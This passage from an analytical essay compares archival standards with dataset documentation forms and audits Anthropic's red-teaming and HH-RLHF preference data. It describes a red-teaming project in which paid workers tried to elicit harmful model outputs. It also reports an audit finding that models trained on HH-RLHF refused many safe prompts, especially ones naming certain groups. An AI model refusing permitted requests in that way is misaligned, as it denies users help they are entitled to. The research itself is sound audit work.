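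The model also counts software as an agent. It defines a mechanism as a process or system that people created and that performs an activity, and its examples include a web crawler, a Mars rover and a chatbot. A language model that writes candidate answers fits this definition reasonably well, but not perfectly, because a mechanism is supposed to act on rules determined by its designer, and nobody wrote down the rules by which a language model picks its words. Still, the mechanism entity allows a description to list the language model version as a participant in the work and link it to the developer responsible for it.

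Two finer distinctions in the model are useful for datasets. One separates the provenance of a set of records from the provenance of the records in it. For example, if an annotator makes a label in March and an engineer assembles the training file in June, a description of how the engineer created the file doesn't cover how the annotator made the label.

The other distinction is between facts that each record can inherit from its set and facts that only summarise the set. If every comparison in a round came from the same activity, a computer can safely copy that fact to each row. It can't do the same with a date range such as "March to June", because no single row dates from the whole period. Dataset documentation often mixes the two kinds of fact. For example, a statement that annotators worked under "instructions that we revised during the project" is a summary, and readers can't work out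 from it which instructions applied to which label.

The International Council on Archives admits that the model is much more complex than its predecessors and that many archives lack the resources to adopt it soon. The application guidelines were still unfinished when the model was released. Archivists also made very little use of the older standard for describing functions. The model's distinctions are worth borrowing, but it is not evidence that busy organisations will fill in a network of linked descriptions.

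### Events, fixity and decisions made in advance

Someone can alter a digital file without leaving a trace, which is mostly not a problem with paper. The Library of Congress' *PREMIS Data Dictionary for Preservation Metadata, Version 3.0* (2015) addresses this with four entities: objects (the things preserved), events (what happened to them), agents (the people or programs responsible) and rights (the permissions that apply).

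The most important rule, given in the Society of American Archivists' *Preservation Metadata Implementation Strategies (PREMIS)*, a short guide to the standard, is that objects never change. If an action alters a file, the result is a new object linked to the old one. For example, an engineer might run a script that removes 4,000 comparisons with very short answers. In ordinary practice, this leaves one file with the same name and 4,000 fewer rows. Under PREMIS, there are two files, plus an event with a date, a description, an outcome and the name of the script.

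Space agencies developed the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a more general model of what a digital archive does, and it later became an international standard. It lists the information an archive must keep with any content so that people can rely on that content later. Provenance information covers the content's origin, changes and custody. Context information relates the content to its surroundings, including why it exists. The archive also keeps fixity information, identifiers and access rights. These categories can hold answers to nearly every audit question, but they are too broad to require those answers, so an archive could satisfy the context category for a preference dataset with a paragraph from a press release.

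ISO 15489, the international standard for managing records, starts appraisal earlier than the others do. Its 2016 edition defines appraisal as analysing an organisation's activities to decide which records it needs to create and how long to keep them, so the work begins before the records exist. This matters for preference data because much of the missing evidence was never captured. If the labelling software doesn't store the version of the instructions with each label, no archivist can recover it five years later. A developer applying ISO 15489 would have to consider what it might later need to prove before the first round of labelling began.

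### Forms written for datasets

Lee (2022), in *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage*, reviews the documentation forms that machine-learning researchers had produced by then and lists four uses for them. The forms can help dataset creators check compliance, guide people who reuse the data, and teach the public. They can also give people whose data is in the dataset a means of recourse, which is the only one of the four uses that comes close to an audit.

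The best-known form is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2018 and modelled on the datasheets that accompany electronic components. It is a long list of open questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data. These focus on the backgrounds of the speakers and annotators, because the meaning of a sentence or label may depend on who produced it.

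Researchers at Google published two later forms in 2022. Data Cards are structured summaries for readers with different levels of expertise, and the template has fields for annotators, their tasks and any transformations of the data. CrowdWorkSheets is the closest to an audit of labelling. Its questions follow the annotation process, covering how the makers framed the task, selected annotators, chose a platform, set pay, analysed disagreement and released the labels.

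Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, promoted by the industry consortium MLCommons. Its core includes a checksum for each file, so it is the only dataset form compared here with built-in fixity. A responsible-AI extension adds fields for the annotation protocol, the number of labels per item and the demographics of annotators.

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* argues that datasheets describe a dataset without measuring its quality, since their questions are open-ended and come with no criteria for a good answer. It proposes DataRubrics, which scores datasets on ten dimensions, including data sources, annotators and quality assurance. Either people or a language model can apply the rubric. The paper reports human scores for 100 papers from the NeurIPS datasets track and language model scores for papers from a range of other conferences. It also compares five documentation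 forms, and credits only DataRubrics and BetterBench, a rubric for benchmarks, with covering annotators' guidelines. The comparison is correct about guidelines but somewhat unfair to datasheets, which it doesn't credit with covering data sources or annotation at all, though the template includes questions about both.

The table lists the elements that each standard or form provides for recording answers to the five audit questions. A dash means that it has no dedicated element, though a writer could usually put the answer in another one.

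| Standard or form | 1. Who judged, on what terms | 2. Instructions in force | 3. Models and settings | 4. Discarded, relabelled, merged | 5. Same file, and trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAD(G) | Creator and its history | – | System design only | Appraisal and destruction, with authority | Custody history |
| Records in Contexts | Agents and positions | Rules and mandates | Mechanisms | Activities, linked record sets | Copies linked to their sources |
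| PREMIS | Agents behind each event | – | Software as agent | Events that change files | Checksums and events |
| OAIS | Provenance, in general | Context, in general | Provenance, in general | Provenance, in general | Fixity |
| ISO 15489 | To decide before creation | To decide before creation | To decide before creation | Documented appraisal and disposal | Controls on custody |
| Datasheets | Who collected, and pay | Notice to participants only | – | Processing; whether raw data survives | Past uses; no checksum |
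| Data statements | Annotators' background | – | – | Reasons for selection | – |
| Data Cards | Annotators and tasks | Task instructions | – | Transformations | Version, no checksum |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Selection, platform and pay | Task design and instructions | – | How makers combined labels | Release and maintenance |
| Croissant with extension | Demographics, platform | Annotation protocol | Tools that label | Processing steps | Checksums |
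| DataRubrics | Score for annotators | Score for guidelines | Human or machine source | Score for quality assurance | – |

The dataset forms are weakest in the third column. Their designers mostly had in mind data that people collect and other people label, so the forms have no place to record a model that writes the material being judged and changes between rounds. In the last column, the entries for custody and checksums address only the first half of the question. The datasheet's question about past uses touches on the second half, whether the named model trained on the file, but the answer is the maker's own statement.

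### A completed datasheet for red-teaming data

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid people to get its models to say harmful things. The researchers published 38,961 of the attacks with a datasheet. The project also produced preference data. At every turn of a conversation, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and Anthropic trained a reward model for harmlessness on those choices.

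The datasheet does well on the first audit question. The workers came from Mechanical Turk, where they earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and Upwork, where they earned at least $20 an hour. Each attack has an anonymous worker number, which is valuable because roughly 50 of the 300 or so workers produced about 80% of the attacks. But the paper counts 324 workers, while the numbers run from 0 to 318, and the datasheet doesn't explain the difference. Also, only 115 workers filled in the demographic survey, and they did so anonymously, so nobody can connect their backgrounds to their judgements.

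The datasheet template has no question about the instructions given to workers. They are public because the answer to another question, about how participants were notified, refers to a screenshot of the task page. The screenshot shows only one version, though the team's answer about ethical review mentions "continuous iterations to the task interface" without giving versions or dates. This gap matters more than it would in most projects because the team deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so workers had to rely on whatever cues the task page gave them at the time.

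Every row lists the model's size and one of four types: a plain language model, one with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, one with rejection sampling, and one trained with RLHF. The paper describes the prompts, but the listed fields don't include a model version, sampling settings or a date. The only date in the collection part of the datasheet is a range: "The data was collected between November 2021 and June 2022."

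The attacks can't all have been collected in a single uniform round. Anthropic trained the reward model on workers' choices between answers from the largest prompted model, and the rejection-sampling and RLHF models both depended on that reward model. So at least some attacks on the prompted model must have come before any attacks on the other two. An auditor can work out this much of the original order by reading the methods section closely, but the datasheet doesn't mention it. There is also no way to tell which of the 17,739 attacks on the prompted model, nearly half the total, came before the reward model and which came after.

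The fourth question, about discarded and changed material, gets the least satisfactory answers. The team answered "No" when asked whether any information is missing from individual instances, but the listed fields include neither the answer that the worker passed over nor the choice itself. The file, which Anthropic keeps in the same repository as its better-known HH-RLHF comparisons, contains the transcript of the conversation but not the comparisons behind the reward model. The answer may well be correct on the form's own terms, since the question excludes information that the makers removed on purpose, but it would still mislead an auditor.

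The rejection-sampling model generated sixteen answers at each turn, ranked them with the reward model and showed the worker only the two ranked least harmful. No field records the other fourteen. In archival terms, this is appraisal by software, and it strongly shapes the labels because workers could only choose between answers the reward model had already selected.

Before release, the team filtered out personal information such as addresses and phone numbers, and it published the filter's code. This is more than most projects do. But the datasheet doesn't include a count of what the filter caught. It describes removing whole instances, while another appendix describes removing the matches, so an auditor can't tell whether entire conversations were removed or only parts of them. Rerunning the code won't help without the unfiltered data. The team answered "Yes." to the template's question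 about whether the raw data survives, but didn't provide the requested link.

The datasheet answer most relevant to the fifth question is about whether anyone has already used the dataset for any task. The team wrote "No". Perhaps they meant the released transcripts, which were new, and not the choices that workers made while producing them. But the same project had already trained a reward model on those choices and used it to train two kinds of language model. Someone who read only the datasheet would miss the dataset's main use.

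According to the datasheet's maintenance section, there is no erratum or plan for updates, and "Anthropic hosts, but does not maintain, the dataset". The datasheet has no checksum, but GitHub, which hosts the dataset, keeps a hashed history of changes that starts with the upload. This history can establish fixity from August 2022 at the earliest, two months after collection ended.

Ganguli and colleagues were unusually open, and these gaps don't suggest evasion. Most of them arise because the template's format encourages short answers where an auditor needs a dated record. The paper fills several of the gaps, but readers have to compare it with the completed template line by line to see this.

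### How much people fill in

Anthropic's team answered most of the template's questions, but many dataset makers document far less. In *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024) used a language model to check 4,041 papers describing scientific datasets for the information that machine-learning forms require. The papers were published in two journals between 2015 and mid-2023. Nearly all of them described how the data was collected (97.4%) and recommended uses for it (97.2%). Only 17 gave any maintenance policy. Among the papers with an annotation process, 3.56% described the annotators.

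The share of papers with annotation that name no method for validating the labels is probably well above the study's best-known figure of about 41%. The paper gives inconsistent rates for those that do name a method. One passage reports 45.80%, which would leave 54% without one, and another reports 30.46%, which would leave about 70%. Only 30.46% fits, because the overall rate has to lie between the two journals' separate rates of 39% and 9.75%. The 41% figure is closer to the study's result for machine-learning papers, of which about 39% named no method.

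For comparison, Giner-Miguelez and colleagues examined 232 dataset papers from NeurIPS between 2021 and 2023, where organisers encourage authors to attach a documentation form. These papers are a better guide to preference data than the journal papers, which mostly cover fields such as genetics and medical imaging and include few datasets with crowdsourced labels. The forms seem to have helped with some kinds of information. Of the NeurIPS papers, 53.88% gave a maintenance policy and 65.08% stated limits on how far the data generalises, against 8.14% in the journals. But only 2.20% described the annotators, an even smaller share than in the journals.

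The study tested only for the presence of information, so a vague sentence counted as much as a precise one. Even its low figures can therefore overstate how well datasets are documented. Testing only for presence also helps explain why Bhardwaj and colleagues could pass 93% of NeurIPS datasets on documentation of annotation. Dataset makers usually explain what the annotators did but not who they were.

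Giner-Miguelez and colleagues conclude that publishers' guidelines are a strong tool, since authors supply what the journals' guidelines explicitly request. The annotator figures suggest a limit to this, because authors skip questions about annotators even though documentation frameworks that NeurIPS recommends include them. Recommending a form may be too weak when the answer is awkward or a contractor holds the information. Many venues don't even recommend one. According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, as of 2025 the machine-learning conferences ICML and ICLR required no checklist or datasheet with a dataset, and the main computer-vision conferences did not even promote them.

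By 2025, most papers in the NeurIPS datasets track had machine-readable metadata, but it helps only to the extent that people fill in its fields. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that many papers that thanked a funder in the text left even funding information out of their metadata, though authors have good reason to report it. The number of datasets with a card or a metadata file is therefore weak evidence of whether an auditor could use that documentation.

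### One finished dataset, described once

Even when answered in full, most dataset forms have a structural problem because the dataset's makers describe it only once, after the work is over, and largely in prose. An archival description can be just as wordy, but it has set fields for transfers, destruction and additions, and in PREMIS each change to a file is a separate entry with a date and a responsible agent. Anthropic's datasheet covers all the changes to the task interface in one clause of an answer about ethics.

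Prose summaries are a particularly poor way to describe rounds. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons in each of five rounds, rewrites the instructions after the second and changes data companies after the third. A datasheet might accurately report two versions of the instructions, two companies and 500,000 comparisons, but a reader could not use it to find the 100,000 labels that the first company's annotators made under the new instructions. Those labels are needed to separate the effect of the rewrite from the effect of the new company.

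The form also leaves out rejected material because it describes the dataset, which no longer contains that material. Dataset makers can answer the datasheet's question on processing by describing their method, without saying how many items they removed, why, or who made the decision.

Defenders of the forms can reply that makers are free to issue new versions. Alkemade, Claeyssens and colleagues (2023) show how this could work in *Datasheets for Digital Cultural Heritage Datasets*, which adapts the datasheet for libraries, archives and museums, whose digital collections grow as they scan more material. Their template adds selection criteria, data provenance and version information. They also describe heritage datasets as the product of several layers of selection, from what an institution happened to acquire to what it chose to digitise. Preference datasets have similar layers, and a form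 with a place for each would already be an improvement. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues likewise want maintainers, errata and plans for retiring a dataset restated with every version, and blame the static form of scientific papers for the lack of such information.

The reply is right that a datasheet can be updated. But versions normally follow releases, and preference data may change many times before the first release. Anthropic collected its red-teaming data over eight months, changed the interface repeatedly and released the data once, so a datasheet updated with every release would have had only one version. For the datasheet to be useful to an auditor, the developer would have to complete a form at the end of each collection round and label each comparison with the form that applies to it. Those forms would serve as series descriptions, so the developer would in effect be doing archival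 description.

Alkemade and colleagues present their template as a first working version and let whoever fills it in choose the questions. This suits a museum with an odd collection, but a developer could answer the questions about rejected material in the first round and drop them in the second. Alkemade and colleagues also report that heritage professionals can find standard forms too rigid for complicated circumstances. They favour combining structured fields with narrative, and having people from different disciplines write the documentation together. For preference data, dates, versions and counts belong in fields because an auditor has to match them to rows, while the reasons for a change need a written explanation.

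### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this documentation. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have had to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025.

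The template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so it includes preference data. But it groups data by source: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, material scraped from the web, user data, synthetic data and other data. It has no separate heading for human feedback. Comparisons from a data company would probably count as a private dataset, for which a general description can be enough, while votes from a chatbot's users would more naturally count as user data. Providers report the size of their training data in very broad bands, and even a large collection of comparisons is tiny next to the pretraining text.

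The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights, so its required section on processing covers respect for copyright and the removal of illegal content. Maemura's complaint that provenance research reduces provenance to sources and rights holders applies here too. The template has no questions about annotators, their instructions or their pay. A provider who keeps training a model on new data must update the summary, normally every six months, which would suit data collected in rounds.

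The Act's stricter duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 10 requires suitable practices for managing training data. These practices must cover the data's origin, the collection process and preparation steps "such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". Providers must also state what they assume the data measures. For preference data, that would mean explaining whose preferences the labels represent and what counts as a better answer. The Act also requires technical documentation that includes labelling procedures, and it mentions datasheets by name.

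These duties don't apply yet. An amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They also cover only high-risk systems, so they won't apply to the comparisons used to train a general chatbot unless someone builds the chatbot's model into such a system.

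Providers of general-purpose models must keep separate technical documentation on how they obtained and selected their training data, and this could contain much of what an auditor needs. They must give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but outside auditors have no right to demand it.

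## Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and its later audits

Without a right to demand records, outside auditors depend on what developers choose to publish. Anthropic published a good deal about HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset of about 170,000 comparisons. The "HH" stands for its two aims, helpful and harmless. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) count more than 200 models trained on the dataset and believe their audit was the first external audit of any preference dataset.

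### Three tranches of comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data. Annotators chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn. They picked one and the conversation continued from there, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, annotators asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* answer.

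Anthropic changed the models behind the interface as the project went on, which gives the dataset three tranches:

| Tranche | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The project's first model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection-sampled | The same model, with a reward model selecting among its answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

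Anthropic had trained the first model to respond as if its prompt began with sample conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. For the rejection-sampled tranche, a reward model trained on the base tranche selected among this model's answers. Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons come from the base tranche, so they provide almost no evidence of how annotators would judge the later models' responses to an attack.

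The name of a tranche doesn't fully identify the models that wrote its answers. A small share of the answers came from smaller models. In the final phase, Anthropic often ran several RLHF models at once, some trained on different mixtures of the two kinds of data. The two answers in a comparison could come from different models.

People wrote parts of some winning answers. During online collection, Anthropic let annotators from the freelance platform Upwork edit a model's answer. It then stored the edited answer as the winner over the original, assuming that the edit was an improvement, and dropped the comparison between the two model answers. Bai and colleagues estimate that this affected less than 10% of the online data, which would be fewer than 2,200 comparisons.

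In the released harmlessness pairs, the "chosen" text is the less harmful answer, which is the one the annotator passed over. The conversation then continued from the more harmful answer, so later comparisons have that answer in their context. In early versions of the experiment, Bai and colleagues asked annotators to pick the *least* harmful answer while trying to provoke harm, which annotators found confusing and often got wrong. Bai and colleagues don't say whether the dataset includes any of those labels. If it does, the annotator's selection marks the more harmful answer in some rows and the less harmful one in others.

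An auditor may be able to tell from the text alone which answer an annotator continued with, because when two comparisons come from the same conversation, the later one contains that answer. In the harmlessness data, it should be the rejected answer from the earlier pair. The text therefore preserves some of the original order within conversations, even if nothing records the order in which the conversations took place.

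### The annotators and their instructions

Anthropic began with US-based workers on Mechanical Turk who held the platform's "master" qualification. It later reviewed only the 20 or so workers who had by then produced roughly 80% of the data. It kept the ones it liked as "select" annotators and hired others through Upwork, which brought the select group to about 30. A larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers mostly did red-teaming. The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons may therefore differ in who judged them as well as in the task.

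The terms of work are fairly well documented. Anthropic tried to pay well above California's minimum wage and raised its rates when slower models made the tasks take longer. It also surveyed both groups about their backgrounds. Of the 28 select annotators who replied, 19 were white and none was over 54. The survey was anonymous, as in the red-teaming project.

Because so few people did so much of the work, a reward model may partly learn their individual habits. An auditor could test for this by training a model on some annotators' labels and measuring how well it predicts the choices of others. This test requires an identifier for each annotator.

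Anthropic's researchers also judged about 320 of the comparisons and agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues call this poor, though they suspect that the sample was unrepresentative. The figure has at least two explanations. If every comparison has a right answer, and researchers and annotators each find it three times in four, independently of each other, they would agree in $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of cases. They would agree about as often if nobody made a mistake but the two groups wanted different things in 37% of cases. Adding annotators would help with careless errors but not with a real difference in values. Anthropic did have annotators rate one another's comparisons, which could have helped to separate the explanations, but Bai and colleagues report no figures from that exercise.

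According to the paper, annotators mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The published instructions are more directive than this suggests. They told annotators to check facts, distrust web links and never reward false claims. They also described how the assistant should behave, for example by politely refusing highly inappropriate requests.

Anthropic added to these instructions over Slack, where it discussed difficult cases with the select annotators every day. The paper reproduces one long message from "an intermediate stage of the project". Its suggestions for harmlessness included asking for important information and treating factual errors as harmful ("view factual inaccuracy as harmful"). Given a polite but wrong medical answer and a rude but correct one, an annotator following this advice might mark the wrong answer as more harmful, while someone outside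 the Slack channel might pick the rude one. The message has no date, and the daily discussions are unpublished, so an auditor can't tell which labels the message influenced.

### What Anthropic selected and discarded

Anthropic made several decisions that an archivist would call appraisal, and it was open about most of them. The most unusual was to assess the annotators instead of their labels. The company looked for people who wrote well and held interesting conversations, conjecturing that they would also be better judges of answers. It had tried more conventional checks, but annotators who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because the choice between answers was harder. Selecting for agreement could therefore have favoured people who asked easy questions.

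This was sensible, but the paper contains some evidence against the conjecture. Anthropic compared annotators' scores for reviewing other people's conversations with its own spot-checks of the conversations they wrote, and found poor agreement. The reviewing scores were noisy, so this result neither refutes nor supports the conjecture. Choosing people by their writing also affected the prompts as much as the labels, since the same people produced both. Anthropic banned a few annotators for very poor work but doesn't say in the paper whether it kept their comparisons.

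The company also discarded every comparison in which the annotator expressed the weakest available preference. The instructions for the helpfulness task told annotators to use the buttons near the middle when two answers were equally good or bad, "especially if both have serious problems". If annotators followed these instructions, the discarded comparisons included pairs in which both answers were bad. Leaving such pairs out of training is reasonable, but they were the best evidence of how often the models gave annotators two bad answers, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

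When training on the comparisons that remained, Anthropic ignored the strength of each preference and gave every binary label equal weight. A slight preference for one recipe over another therefore counted as much as the rejection of a dangerous falsehood. Anyone could later reverse this engineering choice, as long as the strength ratings survived.

### What the released pairs contain

Two further audits, *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) and *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), describe the release as pairs of texts, one chosen and one rejected. Neither description includes a field for the annotator, the date, the model version or the strength of the preference. Anthropic was evidently willing in principle to publish some of this information, since its red-teaming transcripts include anonymous annotator numbers. For the comparisons, an auditor has to rely on Anthropic's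 paper, which describes whole tranches but gives hardly any details about individual rows.

The dataset's size also differs between the paper and the release. The tranches in the paper add up to 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, while Chehbouni and colleagues' statistics for the released training and test files add up to 124,503 and 44,849. Rounding can't explain the roughly 6,500 extra helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness training file alone has 118,263, so the paper's helpfulness figure may exclude the test data, but its harmlessness figure fits only if it includes both files. There may be an innocent explanation, but a count and a hash for each tranche on the day it closed would have resolved the discrepancy.

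### Better models or better annotators?

Anthropic's main claim for the online tranche is that fresh answers from improved models make better training data. Bai and colleagues tested this for helpfulness by training two models with the same settings. They trained one on about 44,000 base comparisons and the other on an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 comparisons from each tranche. Annotators clearly preferred the second model, and neither dataset size nor training settings can explain that preference.

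But the experiment doesn't rule out a change in the annotators. Bai and colleagues say themselves that the pool of annotators was not fixed and that its quality probably improved, and they name this as a possible complication. Let $Q(\pi, p^*)$ be the quality of a model trained on answers from $\pi$ with labels from $p^*$, and let 0 and 1 stand for early and late in the project. The gain from late data then has two parts:

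$$Q(\pi_1, p^*_1) - Q(\pi_0, p^*_0) = \big[Q(\pi_1, p^*_1) - Q(\pi_0, p^*_1)\big] + \big[Q(\pi_0, p^*_1) - Q(\pi_0, p^*_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the benefit of better answers, and the second is the benefit of changed labelling. Both contain $Q(\pi_0, p^*_1)$, the result of training on early answers with late labels, and Anthropic didn't measure it. The formula also leaves out the prompts, which probably changed too, because the Slack message suggested many new kinds of request.

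Other features of the experiment make its result harder to interpret. A third of the mixture was rejection-sampled data, which could account for some or all of the gain. The online third may have included human edits. Anthropic's own annotators also compared the two finished models. If their tastes had shifted during the project, they would tend to prefer a model trained on their recent labels, even if those labels were no better than the old ones.

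The paper's other evidence doesn't settle the question. The final reward model gave higher scores to answers from the later tranches, which was to be expected because Anthropic had optimised the later models to score well on earlier reward models. The same reward model predicted annotators' choices in 74% of held-out base comparisons, 70% of rejection-sampled ones and 67% of online ones. Bai and colleagues conclude that good answers are harder to tell apart. But the labels could also have become less consistent, since Anthropic discouraged repetition and experienced annotators may have turned to more unusual conversations.

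If each label had a date and an annotator number, an auditor could check whether labels in the base tranche became more consistent between its first and last weeks. That tranche used one model throughout, so a change in the models' answers couldn't explain an improvement. The auditor could also repeat the controlled experiment using only people who worked on all three tranches, to see how much of the gain came from replacing annotators. Anthropic could have taken a more direct approach at the time by having its late annotators relabel a sample of the base comparisons. An outsider can still relabel them, but only with people who were in neither the early nor the late group.

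Online training probably helped, since later comparisons cover a range of good answers that rarely appear in the base tranche, but how much of the improvement it explains is unknown. Other developers who cite this result as a reason to collect data in rounds are citing evidence for the combined effect of new models, new prompts, revised guidance and more experienced annotators.

### What the "harmless" answers are like

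Chehbouni and colleagues took a random tenth of the 42,000 preferred answers in the harmlessness data and read them. They had built their categories from an initial set of 400 conversations, and they judged each answer by itself, whether or not it was better than the alternative. Of the 4,200 answers:

- **11.8% were acceptable**, because the model refused for a good reason or explained what was wrong with the request.
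- **44.5% were unhelpful**, for example because the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or said that it didn't understand.
- **43.7% were harmful**, and were preferred only because the alternative was worse.

In one of the harmful examples, a user who claims to be a detective asks whom to frame for a murder and suggests a homeless man. In the preferred answer, the assistant asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead.

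The authors labelled the conversations themselves, with one person per conversation. When they labelled 400 of them a second time, the two passes agreed on the category in roughly seven cases out of ten, a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The total for each category hardly changed, though the published totals for one pass add up to 413 instead of 400. The shares are therefore good enough to show that acceptable answers are a small minority, but an individual row's category is not reliable.

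Chehbouni and colleagues say that annotators had an "illusion of choice" and preferred a failing answer to a toxic one. This slightly misdescribes the task, since annotators were looking for the toxic answer and selected it, and the "harmless" text was the one left over. Bai and colleagues had already acknowledged that a model trained on such data learns what to avoid but gets little guidance on how to respond well to a harmful request.

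To find out what models learn from this, Chehbouni and colleagues used three older language models that had not had extensive safety training. They trained three versions of each: one on the helpfulness data, one on the full dataset, and one on the full dataset without the 4% of comparisons whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then gave each version 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, 25 times each, and measured how often it refused to answer.

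| Model | Refusals of | Helpfulness data only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Safe prompts | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| | Unsafe prompts | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe prompts | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| | Unsafe prompts | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe prompts | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| | Unsafe prompts | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

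The harmlessness data made the models refuse far more unsafe requests, but also many safe ones. On a second set of safe prompts that differed only in the group they mentioned, GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of those about African Americans and 20% of those about older people. The harmlessness prompts mention some groups, including Muslims and Jews, more often than the helpfulness prompts do, and a model can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of danger.

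The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Removing the identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models but reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three, so part of the effect may be a general loss of caution. A control that removed the same number of harmlessness comparisons at random would have helped test this. The refusal counts also come from a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can't distinguish refusals from confused replies. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs of GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, and some of those outputs were confused replies to harmless questions, much like the unhelpful answers in the data.

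### Close pairs and common values

Revel and colleagues examined the dataset using two small open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier model was trained on three other datasets, and the later one on those three and HH-RLHF. Across the 160,800 training pairs, the earlier model scored the annotators' preferred text higher in 57% of cases and the later one in 74%. The later model therefore disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs, despite having been trained on them. In 8% of pairs, the earlier model agreed with the label and the later one did not.

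Training on the dataset still taught the model its main lesson, to prefer harmless texts. With other features held constant, the earlier model scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, and the later model scored them 2.09 points higher. The 26% error rate is also less worrying because Anthropic's much larger reward model did no better on held-out comparisons.

Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label every text for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness. Where its labels on those two features differed between the responses in a pair, they matched the annotators' choice 86% of the time when both reward models agreed with the annotators, and 34% of the time when both disagreed. This suggests that some of the human labels are mistaken or reflect an unusual idea of harm, though models trained on similar text could also share a bias.

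GPT-4 Turbo labeled both responses the same in 73% of pairs. Revel and colleagues take this as a sign that many pairs are nearly indistinguishable, but the labels were yes or no, so an excellent answer and an adequate one would both count as helpful. The discarded strength ratings would be a better test because they record whether the annotators found the choice close.

Obi and colleagues studied which human values appear in the dataset. Five researchers first labelled a trial set of 200 examples and reached high agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). They then labelled 6,501 examples, giving each example one of seven values drawn from a review of philosophical literature. Information seeking accounted for 37% of the examples, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, and justice and rights for 3%. The team trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to every chosen and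 rejected text. People checked 500 of the classifier's results, from this and two other datasets, and found 84% correct.

These figures describe what people talked about better than what they preferred. About three-quarters of the comparisons come from conversations in which Anthropic had told annotators to ask for help, so a large share of them were almost certain to involve information seeking. To learn which values annotators favoured, an auditor has to compare the chosen answer with the rejected one. The classifier is poorly suited to that because it processed at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the shared conversation before the two answers averages about 155 tokens. If the classifier started from the beginning, as such models normally do, it would often have stopped before the two texts differed.

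### Faults in the records and faults in the content

Better records would have exposed some of these problems without anyone reading a conversation, but others are visible only in the text or in the behaviour of models trained on it.

| Problem | Record that would expose it | What only the content can show |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmless" answers that are harmful | The task: annotators picked the worse answer | How common they are (43.7% of the sample) |
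| Failed answers that count as harmless | None, unless annotators could mark both answers as bad | How common they are (44.5%) |
| Human edits among the model answers | A flag on each edited row | – |
| Changes in annotators or guidance | Annotator number, date and version of the instructions | – |
| Pairs too close to call | Strength of each preference | Whether the texts really are similar |
| Groups associated with danger | – | Counts of identity terms, and refusals after training |
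| Attacks that aren't harmful | – | The prompts, such as one about alphabet soup |

Even with perfect documentation, HH-RLHF would still have taught models to refuse harmless questions about some groups, because its most serious faults are in the content. But records would have made those faults easier to find and trace. An auditor who knew the annotator and date of each label could check whether the harmful "chosen" answers came from a few people, or from a period when the instructions were confusing. Chehbouni and colleagues could measure the problem but couldn't use such records to locate its source.

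A good record of how a dataset was made is of little use if it doesn't reach the people who use the data. The 2022 paper explains that annotators picked the more harmful answer, and that this partly accounts for the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in the trained models. Chehbouni and colleagues selected 100 prominent papers that cite it, then excluded four that were inaccessible or barely mentioned the work. Fewer than half were about safety, and many used the dataset only as a benchmark for new training methods. About half mentioned the conflict as a consequence of making models safer, rather than as a result of how Anthropic had collected the data. The selection favours well-known papers because it follows Google Scholar's relevance ranking, but other researchers are also most likely to learn about the dataset from these papers.

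## Llama 2: labels collected in fourteen weekly batches

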